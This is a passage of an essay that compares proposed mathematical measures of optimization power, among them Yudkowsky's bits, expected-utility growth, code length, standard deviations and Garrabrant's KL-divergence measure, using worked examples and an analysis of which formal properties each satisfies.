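Several people in the thread disagreed with Altair's distinction between optimizers and agents. One argued that an agent doesn't have to decide between two gambles, because it could pick one at random. Another imagined a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, and suggested that something like a utility function could describe those frequencies. But the same commenter admitted that it would be rather circular to derive a utility function from a system's typical behaviour and then use it to measure the system's optimization. Others said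 that gradient descent counts as an agent under some published definitions, or that everything has a utility function if trivial ones are allowed. Altair answered that he was using the word "agent" differently, and that he worked entirely in deterministic settings, where there is only one path and the question of how often something happens doesn't arise.

He is right that a process can optimize without having utilities. We can say that probes roll downhill into a crater without assigning the crater any preferences about gambles. But Bagiński's comparison is a problem for the person doing the measuring, whether or not the things being measured make choices. Two versions of gradient descent can start from random settings, with one producing the bold agent's results and the other the cautious agent's. Neither has chosen between lotteries, but an engineer who wants to know which optimizes better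 still has to compare them.

Working in deterministic settings postpones this difficulty. A coin toss may follow deterministic laws, but people who don't know exactly how the coin started still face two possible results. In *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* (November 2025), Altair includes stochastic processes, which have randomness built in, among the frameworks he finds useful. He also notes that one can convert a stochastic process into a certain kind of deterministic system and back. Converting it to the deterministic form turns uncertainty about each step into uncertainty about the starting state, so the gambles remain. The post doesn't propose a new way to score them.

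Alfred Harwood, who has collaborated on Dovetail's projects, has recently explained a 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that compares how far controllers can reduce a system's entropy with and without observing its state. Entropy is easy to apply to uncertain results, but it doesn't depend on how the outcomes are ranked.

The wiki itself supports much of the critics' case. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* says that an ordering is enough to tell whether a path is going up, but that comparing how strongly two paths optimize typically takes more, such as a probability measure "or even a utility function". Another page, also called *Optimization*, lists duration and distance up the ordering as measures for every case, adds bits and power where there is a probability measure, and includes expected utility only where the system contains an identifiable optimizer.

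That division seems sensible for single paths. For a process with uncertain results, one can report how often it reaches each score without choosing an attitude to risk. The bold agent gets 3 bits half the time and 1.42 bits the other half, while the cautious agent gets 2 bits 99% of the time and 1 bit otherwise. To judge which agent is better, one has to say how much the outcomes are worth.

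## How has expected utility been built into the measure?

An optimizer can get a good score and still miss something vastly better. In 2012, years before he defended rankings, Altair gave this as a reason to bring expected utility into the measure. Suppose two optimizers achieve outcomes of equal utility, and in both cases a random outcome would have been at least as good a quarter of the time. The first could have done only slightly better, while the second missed outcomes that were enormously better. Both score 2 bits, although the first seems more impressive. Altair also noticed that we might call the second more impressive instead if it had escaped terrible possibilities that the first never faced.

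*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a similar case with three outcomes. Getting the second best should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. But if all three are equally likely by default, the second best scores 0.58 bits in both cases.

### The improbability of a plan

Yudkowsky made a suggestion of his own in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If we know the probable consequences of every plan and have a utility function, we can calculate how improbable it is for a plan to have such a high expected utility:

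score(plan) = −log₂(share of all plans with at least as high an expected utility)

This needs a measure over plans instead of outcomes. Suppose a plan consists of picking two of the eight outcomes, possibly the same one twice, and tossing a fair coin to decide between them. There are 64 such plans, which we can weight equally. Picking X6 twice guarantees X6, and six plans have an expected utility of at least 6, so this plan scores 3.42 bits. A coin toss between X4 and X7 scores 2.68 bits, because ten plans do at least as well.

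The new version improves on the expected score, which gave both of these prospects 2 bits. It also responds to changes in utility. If X7 is worth ten trillion, the coin toss scores 3.19 bits and the guaranteed X6 scores only 2.

But the utilities affect the score only by ranking the plans, so Altair's problem recurs with plans in place of outcomes. Raising X7 from ten trillion to ten quadrillion doesn't change the order of the 64 plans, so every score stays the same, even though somebody who settled for X6 has now missed a gain a thousand times as large.

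The weights on plans are also hard to justify, as were the weights on Armstrong's list of lotteries. Adding 960 useless plans that all lead to X0 raises the score of the plan that guarantees X6 by 4 bits.

### A share of the default utility

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried a different approach in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. They replaced the tail mass with the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Since the zero point of utility is arbitrary, they measured each utility from the worst outcome:

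score(x) = −log₂( A ÷ B )

B is the sum, over all outcomes, of default probability × (utility − utility of the worst outcome). A is the same sum, taken only over outcomes at least as good as x.

The eight utilities add up to 28, of which X6 and X7 contribute 13, so X6 scores log₂(28 ÷ 13), or 1.11 bits, and X7 scores 2 bits. Changing the utilities to 100, 110, ..., 170 doesn't affect the scores, because the subtraction cancels the change in zero point and the division cancels the change in unit.

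The formula does penalize missed opportunities. If X7 is worth 70 instead of 7, the score of X6 falls to 0.26 bits. Unfortunately, the score of X7 also falls, from 2 bits to 0.38, so getting the best outcome scores lower when that outcome is worth more. Making the achieved outcome better without changing its rank adds the same amount to A and B, which brings their ratio closer to 1. Raising X6 from 6 to 6.99 therefore lowers its score from 1.11 to 1.05 bits.

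The formula doesn't handle the three-outcome case either. The worst outcome contributes nothing to A or B, so the other two account for all the utility. The second-best outcome therefore scores 0 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also objected that adding a made-up outcome with zero probability and a very low utility can make the formula's score arbitrarily low. They argued that nearly all of the default utility would then come from avoiding that outcome, and that the optimizer gets no credit because avoiding it is guaranteed. Their follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), repeats the claim.

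The formula gives a different result. Suppose the impossible outcome has utility −M. Each of the eight real outcomes is now M units further above the worst one, so the share for X6 is (13 + 2M) ÷ (28 + 8M). As M grows, this approaches 2/8, and the score approaches the original 2 bits:

| Utility of the impossible outcome | Score of X7 | Score of X6 | Score of X4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.00 | 1.11 | 0.35 |
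| −10 | 2.67 | 1.71 | 0.80 |
| −100 | 2.95 | 1.96 | 0.97 |
| −1,000 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Original score, for comparison | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The same thing happens with any default distribution. When the worst outcome is bad enough, all the real outcomes are about equally far above it, so a share of the utility becomes a share of the probability. Avoiding the terrible outcome is guaranteed, as they wrote, but this adds to both A and B.

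They were still right that the measure is fragile. Adding an outcome that can't happen nearly doubles the score of X6 and removes the information about utilities that the formula was supposed to include. An excellent outcome that is possible but unlikely does push the scores towards zero. If we add an outcome with a default probability of one in a million and a utility of a trillion, X6 and X7 each score less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit.

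One commenter proposed measuring utility from the status quo instead of the worst outcome. The reply was that the status quo is already in the formula as the default expected utility, and that measuring from it would mean dividing by zero, because the gains and losses around an average cancel out. Other reference points allow negative scores. If we measure from X3, for example, X7 scores 0 bits and X6 scores −0.81, even though they are the two best outcomes.

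### The growth rate of expected utility

In 2012, Altair proposed a measure that applies from moment to moment. He wanted it to be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when falling. He also wanted a constant amount of optimization to make expected utility grow exponentially, because he thought it natural for optimizers to improve themselves and get better and better returns.

The plain rate of change has the right sign, but a process that gains 2 units every day grows in a straight line. Dividing by the current expected utility gives a percentage growth rate, and a constant percentage does produce exponential growth. The sign is then wrong for negative utilities, since a fall from −10 to −11 comes out as growth of 10%. Altair therefore divided by the absolute value, although he found this rather ad hoc:

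optimization power = rate of change of expected utility ÷ |expected utility|

*Optimisation Measures* adapts this to a single action by dividing the gain over the default expected utility by that default. In the eight-outcome example, guaranteeing X6 raises expected utility from 3.5 to 6, so it scores 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 0.71. The same preferences can be represented by utilities from 100 to 170, and guaranteeing X6 then scores 25 ÷ 135, or 0.19. If we instead subtract 3.5 from each of the original utilities, the preferences are still the same, but the default is 0 and we can't calculate a score.

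The arbitrary zero can also reverse a comparison between two processes. Suppose one process raises expected utility from 1 to 2 and another raises it from 4 to 6. The first increase is 100% and the second is 50%. If we add 10 to every utility, the increases become 9% and 14%.

Altair knew the measure needed a real zero, and he argued that there might be one. He noted that nobody would assign a stubbed toe 1,000,000 units of utility and a new car 1,002,000. Every optimizer also needs resources, such as energy or computer hardware, and can't do anything without them, so he suggested treating having no resources as zero utility.

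A reader objected that the toe example concerns changes in utility, which don't determine a zero point for the whole scale. The reader also thought Altair was confusing the world's current utility with the resources for improving it later. This second objection seems right, since a person can have plenty of money in a terrible world. The reader was more sympathetic to setting zero at the utility the world would have without the agent. That would remove the arbitrariness of the zero point, but if we also use that world as the default, the formula divides by zero.

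The same reader also questioned the demand for exponential growth. Optimizers may achieve it because their optimization power is growing, in which case constant power should produce slower growth. The plain rate of change would then be good enough, though its value would still depend on the unit of utility.

Negative utilities are a problem even with the absolute value. A process that starts at −10 and keeps a constant positive growth rate approaches 0 but never reaches it. Altair answered that expected utility should always be positive while an optimizer with that utility function exists, but this again relies on a natural zero.

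### Code length

The fourth approach does give an answer in bits. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents writing as johnswentworth (2021), showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in a suitable code.

His example is building a house. Suppose a code for describing a building site is designed on the assumption that the site probably has a house on it. The code gives a site with a house a shorter description than a site with piles of lumber, so turning the lumber into a house shortens the description.

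In general, the most efficient code for a probability distribution q uses −log₂ q(x) bits to describe outcome x. To turn a utility function into a code, we choose any positive number α and make the probabilities exponential in utility:

q(x) = 2^(α × utility of x) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of 2^(α × utility) over all the outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the negative logarithm gives:

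code length of x = log₂ Z − α × utility of x

Averaging over whatever outcomes an action might produce then gives:

expected code length = log₂ Z − α × expected utility

Z doesn't depend on the action. The action with the shortest expected description is therefore always the one with the highest expected utility.

If α is 1 in the eight-outcome example, Z is 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 128 = 255. X7 takes 0.99 bits to describe, X6 takes 1.99, and each further step down the ranking adds one bit. The default distribution averages 4.49 bits. Guaranteeing X6 saves 2.5 bits compared with the default, while an even gamble between X4 and X7 saves 2.

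These savings rank the two prospects correctly, and an action that changes nothing saves nothing. But the 2.5 bits are simply the gain in expected utility, 6 − 3.5. If the utilities run from 100 to 170 instead, guaranteeing X6 saves 25 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* criticises the measure because one action's extra bits over another are exactly its extra units of utility, so rescaling the utilities rescales the bits. Wentworth himself points out that each utility function has a family of codes, one for every α, and that they all lead to the same choices.

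These bits are easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's, as a discussion in the comments on Wentworth's post shows. A reader imagined a world with 2^100 possible states, of which someone likes three quarters and hates the rest. Restricting the world to the states this person likes reduces the number of bits needed to specify the state from 100 to only 99.58, however much the person hates the others. Wentworth regarded this as a strength. He replied that a change in utility is large or small only in comparison with other changes in the same utility function, whereas compression provides a meaningful size.

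However, the 0.42 bits in this example is the original optimization score, −log₂(3/4). If the liked states have utility 1 and the hated ones 0, avoiding the hated states saves an average of 0.25 × α bits in the code built from those utilities, which can be any positive number depending on α. So the size Wentworth defended comes from counting states, not from his equivalence with expected utility.

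Another reader was puzzled that utility can be unlimited while a description can't be shorter than 0 bits. If every extra paperclip adds one unit of utility and the number of paperclips has no limit, Z is infinite and so is every code length. Wentworth's solution is to keep only the differences between code lengths. If we limit the number of paperclips and then raise the limit, the part of the code length that goes to infinity is the same for every outcome, and each extra paperclip still shortens the code by α bits. This works, but it leaves a relative scale with no zero point, much like the original utility function.

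Wentworth hoped the equivalence would help explain what utility functions mean, and measurement wasn't his main purpose. The expected code length is the entropy of the distribution of outcomes an action produces, plus that distribution's KL divergence from q. If the entropy can't change, maximizing expected utility means bringing that distribution as close to q as possible.

If the entropy can change, resembling q may not be best. In the eight-outcome example, matching q exactly gives an average code length of 1.96 bits, because q gives X7 a probability of only about one half, while guaranteeing X7 gives 0.99 bits. A commenter noted more generally that an agent with full control would pick the best outcome and reduce the entropy to zero. Wentworth's post shows how to keep the entropy fixed by including extra random variables in the description. If an action decides whether an outcome depends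 on a coin toss or a die roll, we can suppose that both always happen and record both results, so the total entropy is the same either way. MacDermott later commented that the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses the same construction, converting a utility function into a probability distribution over preferred outcomes.

### Could the scale come from the optimizer?

One reply to the criticism of Wentworth's bits is that real systems may have a natural scale for utility. A commenter suspected that they choose options with probabilities exponential in utility, so they pick better options more often but don't always pick the best. The scale then has a meaning, because it determines how large a difference in utility has to be before it has much effect on the system's choices.

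Suppose a system chooses X6 over X5 twice as often as the reverse. Then α is 1 if their utilities are 6 and 5, and 0.1 if they are 160 and 150. The product of α and the difference in utility is the same in both cases, so guaranteeing X6 saves 2.5 bits on either scale.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought this might well be true, but asked how to find the scale and where it comes from. Later work by MacDermott and colleagues on maximum entropy goal-directedness provides one answer, since it fits such a number (β) to a system's behaviour.

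That makes the scale observable, but it may not be the right scale for results. Suppose a second system has the same utility function but prefers X6 to X5 by 1,024 to 1, so its α is 10. If both systems bring about X6, the first saves 2.5 bits and the second 25, although the result is the same. A system that always chooses the best option has an infinite α, so every improvement it makes counts as infinite. MEG stays finite because it doesn't multiply β by the utility gained. However, it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour rather than how good the result was.

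### Standard deviations

The commenter who had objected to listing ways of breaking the laws of physics recommended giving up on bits. A measure that takes utility into account should vary smoothly with utility, the commenter argued, and this generally conflicts with counting bits because the default distribution of utility can have any shape. One alternative is:

improvement = (expected utility of the action − default expected utility) ÷ standard deviation of utility under the default

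The standard deviation measures how widely the default utilities vary around their average. In the eight-outcome example it is 2.29, so guaranteeing X6 is an improvement of 1.09 standard deviations. Guaranteeing X7 scores 1.53, the gamble between X4 and X7 scores 0.87, and an action that changes nothing scores 0. Shifting or rescaling the utilities does not change these scores.

Readers of Altair's 2012 post had proposed something similar. The reader who suggested random outputs as a baseline first proposed dividing an agent's gain by the average expected utility of its options. Another reader pointed out that this makes no sense if the average is zero or negative, and recommended dividing by the standard deviation of the options' expected utilities instead. For the 64 coin-toss plans, that standard deviation is 1.62, so guaranteeing X6 is 1.54 standard deviations above the average plan.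 This is higher than 1.09 because averaging two outcomes makes the plans' expected utilities vary less than the outcomes' utilities.

The number of bits corresponding to one standard deviation depends on how the default utilities are distributed. If a fair coin decides between success and failure by default, a guaranteed success is one standard deviation above the default average and scores 1 bit on the original measure. If the default utilities follow a normal distribution, a result one standard deviation above the average scores about 2.66 bits.

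A different commenter had proposed this last calculation as a new measure, which takes an action's expected utility and finds the default probability of doing at least that well. Somebody replied that this was just Yudkowsky's definition, and the commenter conceded. The reply is correct for a guaranteed outcome. For a gamble, the utilities affect the score, but only by determining where the gamble ranks among the outcomes. The gamble between X4 and X7 ranks just below X6 and scores 2 bits. If X7 is worth ten trillion, the gamble ranks between X6 and X7 and scores 3 bits, the same as getting X7 for certain.

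Measuring in standard deviations resolves only half of Altair's original complaint. If X7 is worth ten trillion, guaranteeing X6 scores 0.38 standard deviations below the default, which is reasonable because leaving things alone would have given a one-in-eight chance of ten trillion. But if X0 is worth minus ten trillion instead, the score for guaranteeing X6 falls from 1.09 standard deviations above the default to 0.38, even though it now avoids a disaster. The disaster lowers the default average, but it increases the standard deviation by even more. Guaranteeing X1 also scores 0.38, because the differences among the other outcomes are now tiny compared with the standard deviation.

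The measure can't be used with distributions whose outcomes are so extreme that the standard deviation is infinite. It also fails when the default outcome is certain, because the standard deviation is then zero and even the slightest improvement is measured as infinite.

The commenter thought standard deviations would suit weak optimizers, for which the whole default distribution is relevant. For strong optimizers that come close to the best possible outcome, the same comment suggests the fraction of the possible improvement that they achieve:

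fraction achieved = (expected utility of the action − default expected utility) ÷ (highest possible utility − default expected utility)

Guaranteeing X7 gives 1, and guaranteeing X6 gives 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 0.71. The 0.71 happens to equal the first figure from Altair's measure, but this measure still gives 0.71 when the utilities run from 100 to 170.

The fraction requires a highest possible utility and a finite default average. The second requirement can fail in forecasting. Suppose a forecaster's utility is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. The highest possible utility is 0, for complete confidence in the right answer. But if the default forecaster has any chance of giving zero probability to something that then happens, the default average is minus infinity.

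The fraction also depends on which outcomes count as possible. Adding an outcome worth 1,000 that nobody could bring about lowers the fraction for guaranteeing X6 from 0.71 to 0.0025.

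## Can one measure have all the properties wanted of it?

Every formula so far has some flaw. In *Optimisation Measures* (August 2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether a better one exists. They followed the example of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who listed a few properties that a measure of information should have and showed that essentially one formula has them. Their own list led to a mostly negative result.

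They assume a finite number of outcomes. A measure takes a default distribution, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function, and it returns a number, which may be infinite. They wanted it to have these properties:

- Continuity: a slight change in any of the three inputs changes the score only slightly.
- Indifference to the unit: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
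- Indifference to the zero point: adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change the score.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action with the same expected utility as the default scores 0.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
- Linearity in mixtures: if a coin toss decides between two actions, the toss scores the average of their scores, and likewise for other odds.
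- Being "interesting and not weird".

Linearity means that each outcome has its own score and an action's score is the average of its outcomes' scores, just as entropy is the average surprisal. "Not weird" mainly excludes formulas that let an impossible outcome distort the score. To be "interesting", a measure must offer insights that are hard to get directly from utility functions, so it can't just be expected utility.

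One reader questioned strict monotonicity. Someone who wants money could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives the robbery a lower score, even though the robbery may be much harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. The rest of the argument depends on this choice about what to measure.

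### What the six formal properties leave

The first proposition in *Optimisation Measures* is that a measure has the first six properties only if it is expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit. The eight-outcome example shows why.

By linearity, every score is an average of the scores for guaranteeing each of the eight outcomes, so we need to know only those eight. None of them can be infinite. If X7 scored infinity, every gamble with some chance of X7 and no outcome that scores minus infinity would also score infinity, and strict monotonicity couldn't hold among those gambles.

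Strict monotonicity then determines the spacing. A guaranteed X3 has an expected utility of 3, and so does a gamble with a 3/7 chance of X7 and a 4/7 chance of X0. If the gamble scored higher, we could move a tiny amount of probability from X7 to X0 and it would still score higher than X3 despite its lower expected utility, which strict monotonicity forbids. If the gamble scored lower, we could improve it slightly and get the opposite contradiction. X3's score is therefore exactly 3/7 of the way from X0's score to X7's. The same argument places X1 at 1/7, X2 at 2/7 and so on, so the scores are spaced like the utilities. For the general case, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which two utility functions that rank all lotteries identically can differ only in zero point and unit.

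The default has to score 0, and its expected utility is 3.5, so 3.5 becomes the new zero. This leaves:

score(action) = k × (expected utility of the action − default expected utility)

Here k is a positive number that may depend on the default distribution and the utility function, but not on the action. Indifference to the unit means that k is divided by ten if all utilities are multiplied by ten. Continuity means that k has no sudden jumps. Conversely, any formula of this form has all six properties.

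*Optimisation Measures* suggests dividing the gain by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. If those outcomes are X7 and X0, guaranteeing X6 scores 2.5 ÷ 7, or 0.36. This works only if the first outcome is better than the second. If they tie, the paper sets every gain to infinity in a footnote, so large and small gains score the same. Dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest utilities avoids the problem.

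The two measures that a commenter proposed under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also have this form. k is 1 ÷ 2.29 for the measure that counts standard deviations, and 1 ÷ 3.5 for the one that takes the fraction of the possible improvement. All three measures give a guaranteed X6 1.25 times the score of the gamble between X4 and X7, because the gains in expected utility are 2.5 and 2 respectively.

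The introduction to *Optimisation Measures* claims that the properties can't all hold at once, which is more than the proposition proves. Some clever choice of k might still be interesting, and the post later calls the result only "moderately strong evidence" against that. But k matters only for comparisons across tasks, which are hard to interpret. When we compare actions under one default and one utility function, k just sets the unit. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asked whether two otherwise identical agents, one with an easy goal and the other with an impossible one, should score the same because they are equally capable, or whether the successful one should score higher. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's side of the exchange favoured the successful one, but granted that such comparisons can be unfair.

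### The trouble with constant utilities

The proposition has a gap. It allows every possible utility function, including constant ones, which value all outcomes equally.

Suppose we start with the utilities 0, 1, ..., 7 and keep halving them. The score for guaranteeing X6 never changes, because the measure is indifferent to the unit. But the utilities approach 0 for every outcome, and when all utilities are 0, no action changes expected utility, so every action scores 0. Continuity then requires the score for guaranteeing X6 to approach 0, and since it never changes, it must have been 0 from the start. The same argument works for every action and every utility function, so everything scores 0, which violates strict monotonicity. The six formal properties, taken literally, therefore contradict each other. The proposition is still true, but only because no measure satisfies either side of it.

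The footnote on continuity doesn't remove the problem. It says that with finitely many outcomes, the only reasonable measure of closeness between utility functions is Euclidean distance, and the shrinking utilities approach a constant under that measure. The post originally had a cruder version of the problem. It asked for indifference to multiplication by any number from zero up, and multiplying by zero makes a utility function constant in one step. The post was corrected after a reader pointed out that the number should be positive, but continuity still produces the same result gradually.

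Excluding constant utility functions solves this problem. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which studies agents with randomly generated goals, does nearly the same by assuming that such functions have probability zero. This excludes little of interest, since an agent that is indifferent to everything has nothing to optimize. The commenter's two measures need a further condition, because both divide by zero if the best outcome is certain by default. Requiring every outcome to have a nonzero default probability is enough. With these two restrictions, measures with all six formal properties exist.

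### A case where the original score prefers the worse action

Yudkowsky's score, averaged over an action's results, is linear and doesn't depend on the unit or zero point chosen for utility. It isn't continuous, because scores jump when two outcomes become equally good. It also gives the default more than 0 bits. *Optimisation Measures* shows, using an example with three outcomes, that it isn't strictly monotone either.

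The outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of 1/3. Action A guarantees the middle outcome, while action B leads to the worst or the best with equal probability.

| | Expected utility | Expected score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 3 | 0.58 |
| Action B | 2 | 0.79 |
| Default | 2.33 | 0.72 |

Action B has the highest score but the lowest expected utility. It scores higher than an action that improves matters, even though it is worse than doing nothing. This happens because the best outcome scores 1.58 bits and the middle one only 0.58, although their utilities are almost equal.

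The measure based on shares of the default utility also fails on this example. Under it, the middle outcome scores 0 and the best scores 0.81, so action A scores 0 and action B scores 0.40.

### Garrabrant's measure

If only expected utility has all of the first six properties, a new measure must lack at least one of them. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested a measure that lacks linearity. It is based on "disturbance", which is how much an action changes the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well. Any disturbance beyond that is wasted and does not count.

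MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by KL divergence, although they mention that other choices are possible. For an action that raises expected utility:

score(action) = smallest KL(default, q) among all distributions q with at least as high an expected utility as the action

KL(p, q) = sum over all x of p(x) × log₂( p(x) ÷ q(x) )

Guaranteeing X6 in the eight-outcome example is an infinite disturbance by this formula, because it reduces the probability of the other seven outcomes to zero. But other distributions also have an expected utility of 6. The one closest to the default gives X7 a probability of 65%, leaves X6 at its default 12.5%, and spreads the remaining 23% over the other outcomes. It diverges from the default by 1.07 bits, which is the score of X6.

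KL divergence isn't symmetric, so KL(q, default) gives a different measure:

| Prospect | Expected utility | Original expected score | Garrabrant's measure, as written | With the divergence reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X7 for certain | 7 | 3 | infinite | 3 |
| X6 for certain | 6 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| X4 or X7, evenly | 5.5 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| X4 for certain | 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Default | 3.5 | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |

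Both versions correct two oddities of the original score. The gamble now scores less than a guaranteed X6, and an action that changes nothing scores 0.

In the reversed version, the best distribution for reaching an average of 6 makes each outcome about 1.97 times as likely as the next one down, so X7 has a probability of 49%, X6 has 25%, and so on. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) proves, for a different purpose, a result that explains this exponential pattern. If a decision-maker receives an expected reward but is penalized for KL divergence from a reference distribution, the unique best choice is the reference distribution reweighted exponentially by reward. Any other distribution with the same expected reward must diverge further, since otherwise it would be at least as good a choice.

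### Which way round?

The two versions give similar scores for modest improvements but very different ones near the maximum. For example, the tidying robot's room has a default probability of 1/2048 of being tidy. There are only two outcomes, so the closest distribution that does as well as the robot's is the robot's own. A robot that always succeeds scores infinity on the written version and 11 bits on the reversed version, which matches Yudkowsky's score. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it scores 6.6 bits on the written version and 10.8 on the reversed one. The written version depends mostly on how rare failure has become, and each tenfold reduction in failures adds about 3.3 bits.

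*Optimisation Measures* describes the written version as interesting and "not obviously weird", but adding an impossible outcome can badly distort its scores. Suppose we add an outcome with utility 1,000 and a default probability of zero. A distribution that gives this outcome a probability of 0.25% reaches an expected utility of 6, and its divergence from the default is less than 0.004 bits. The score of a guaranteed X6 therefore falls from 1.07 bits to almost zero. The "not weird" requirement was meant to exclude this kind of brittleness.

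The reversed version doesn't have this fault, because any distribution that gives probability to an impossible outcome is infinitely far from the default. But a very good outcome that is possible but rare still lowers the scores in both versions.

Reversing the divergence makes the measure discontinuous. If the utility of X6 rises from 6 to 6.99, guaranteeing X7 still scores 3 bits. If it rises to 7, an even split between X6 and X7 does equally well, and the score drops to 2 bits. With the divergence in its original direction, guaranteeing X7 scores infinity in both cases, so the score doesn't jump.

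The reversed measure is also what Yudkowsky's original score gives per copy in the long run, when many independent copies of a problem are scored together and their utilities add. If every copy of the example ends in X6, the original score is 1.71 bits per copy for two copies, 1.25 for ten and about 1.05 for a hundred. By Cramér's theorem, a standard result in probability, it approaches the reversed score of 1.01. This makes the reversed measure the better of the two for most purposes, even though it isn't continuous.

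### Losses

The formula gives 0 to any action that lowers expected utility, because the default already does at least as well. To measure losses, *Optimisation Measures* starts from the action's distribution, finds the smallest disturbance that would restore the default expected utility, and counts it as a negative score.

The post claims that the combined measure is strictly monotone. It proves this for gains and says that the case of losses is similar, but the claim fails for losses. Guaranteeing X3 has an expected utility of 3. The nearest distribution that restores 3.5 keeps X3 at 87.5% and gives the rest to X7, so the score is −0.19 bits. A 40% chance of X7 and a 60% chance of X0 has a lower expected utility, 2.8, but changing the odds to 50–50 restores 3.5, so the score is −0.03 bits. The second action is worse but scores higher because adjusting the odds of a gamble changes the distribution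 less than moving probability away from a guaranteed outcome.

A footnote mentions an alternative measure, meant for deliberate rather than accidental harm, that counts the smallest disturbance from the default that would do at least as badly. This measure depends only on the action's expected utility, so it is strictly monotone. In the eight-outcome example, it also treats gains and losses symmetrically, and guaranteeing X1 scores −1.07 bits.

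### Which formula has which property

The table applies when utilities aren't constant and every outcome has a nonzero default probability. Its entries for the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure use the mirror-image treatment of losses.

| Measure | Continuous | Ignores the unit | Ignores the zero point | 0 if expected utility is unchanged | Strictly monotone | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
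| Original expected score | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Share of default utility | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Growth of expected utility | yes, unless the default average is 0 | yes | no | yes | yes, unless the default average is 0 | yes |
| Code length saved | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Standard deviations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fraction of possible improvement | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
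| Garrabrant's, as written | yes | yes | yes | yes | for gains only | no |
| Garrabrant's, reversed | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The growth measure comes from Altair, who wouldn't count the lack of one property as a fault, since he put a natural zero of utility at having no resources. In *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), he added that negative utility would then have to mean that the process "anti-exists", which makes the process even less likely to get started.

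Code length is continuous even for constant utilities, where every saving is 0. The contradiction does not apply to it because the number of bits depends on the unit in which utility is measured.

Only the standard-deviation measure and the fraction have "yes" in every column. The fraction fails the "not weird" test because an impossible outcome with a very high utility changes it. Impossible outcomes don't affect the standard-deviation measure, so its only shortcoming for MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel is that it is rescaled expected utility. That hardly matters to someone who only wants to compare results on one task.

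### What giving up linearity costs

Without linearity, a gamble's score is no longer the average of its outcomes' scores. In the reversed version, guaranteeing X7 scores 3 bits and guaranteeing X4 scores 0.03 bits, an average of 1.52, but an even gamble between them scores 0.60. In the written version, the average is infinite and the gamble scores 0.62.

With a linear measure, an engineer can test a real system by running it a thousand times, scoring each result and averaging the scores. With Garrabrant's measure, that average is too high whenever the results vary among outcomes better than the default, so the engineer has to average the utilities first and then calculate one score. The score also depends on when the engineer calculates it, since the gamble scores 0.60 bits before the coin lands and either 3 or 0.03 bits afterwards.

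*Optimisation Measures* compares this to having entropy without having information. It adds that readers who didn't care for the analogy with information theory may not miss linearity. The post also suggests asking only for convexity, which requires a gamble to score no more than the average of its parts. Garrabrant's measure is convex for gains but concave for losses, so it isn't convex overall. When a reader asked whether convexity was a promising direction, the answer was that the authors hadn't looked into it.

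One author told the same reader that indifference to the unit and the zero point should definitely stay, while strict monotonicity and the zero for unchanged expected utility could probably go. But the author said one would first need an argument about what the measure is supposed to measure. This seems right. Any strictly monotone measure ranks actions the same way expected utility does, so it can add something new only in the size of the differences. Crediting the robber's skill requires a measure that can rank actions differently from expected utility.

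### Doubts about the search

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ended with three reasons the project might be misguided. Utility functions may already be the right concept, since they measure optimization directly, whereas probabilities don't measure information directly. The right concept may instead have nothing to do with utility, as Altair believes. Or the analogy with Shannon may put form over substance, and progress may require a clear use for the measure, so that one can tell whether a proposal works.

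One commenter took a position between the first two options, holding that "utility function" and "optimization" name two different natural concepts, and that maximizing a utility function is a special case of optimization with extra structure. In *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), Bagiński found that an ordering alone leaves too many comparisons undecided, which makes the second option less attractive.

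The post recommended that further work look at sequences of actions. Shannon required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each. A similar rule for optimization would be that the score for going from a first distribution to a second, plus the score for going from the second to a third, equals the score for going directly from the first to the third.

Even fewer measures satisfy this rule along with the other six properties. In the formula with k, the two steps have different defaults, so their scores add up only if k is the same for both. The fraction of possible improvement therefore fails. An action that raises expected utility from 3.5 to 5.25 achieves half of the possible improvement, and a second that raises it to 7 achieves all of the rest. The two scores sum to 1.5, while going directly from 3.5 to 7 scores 1. The number of standard deviations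 fails for the same reason. Dividing by the gap between the highest and lowest utilities gives scores that do add up (0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5), but one impossible outcome with an extreme utility can change that gap.

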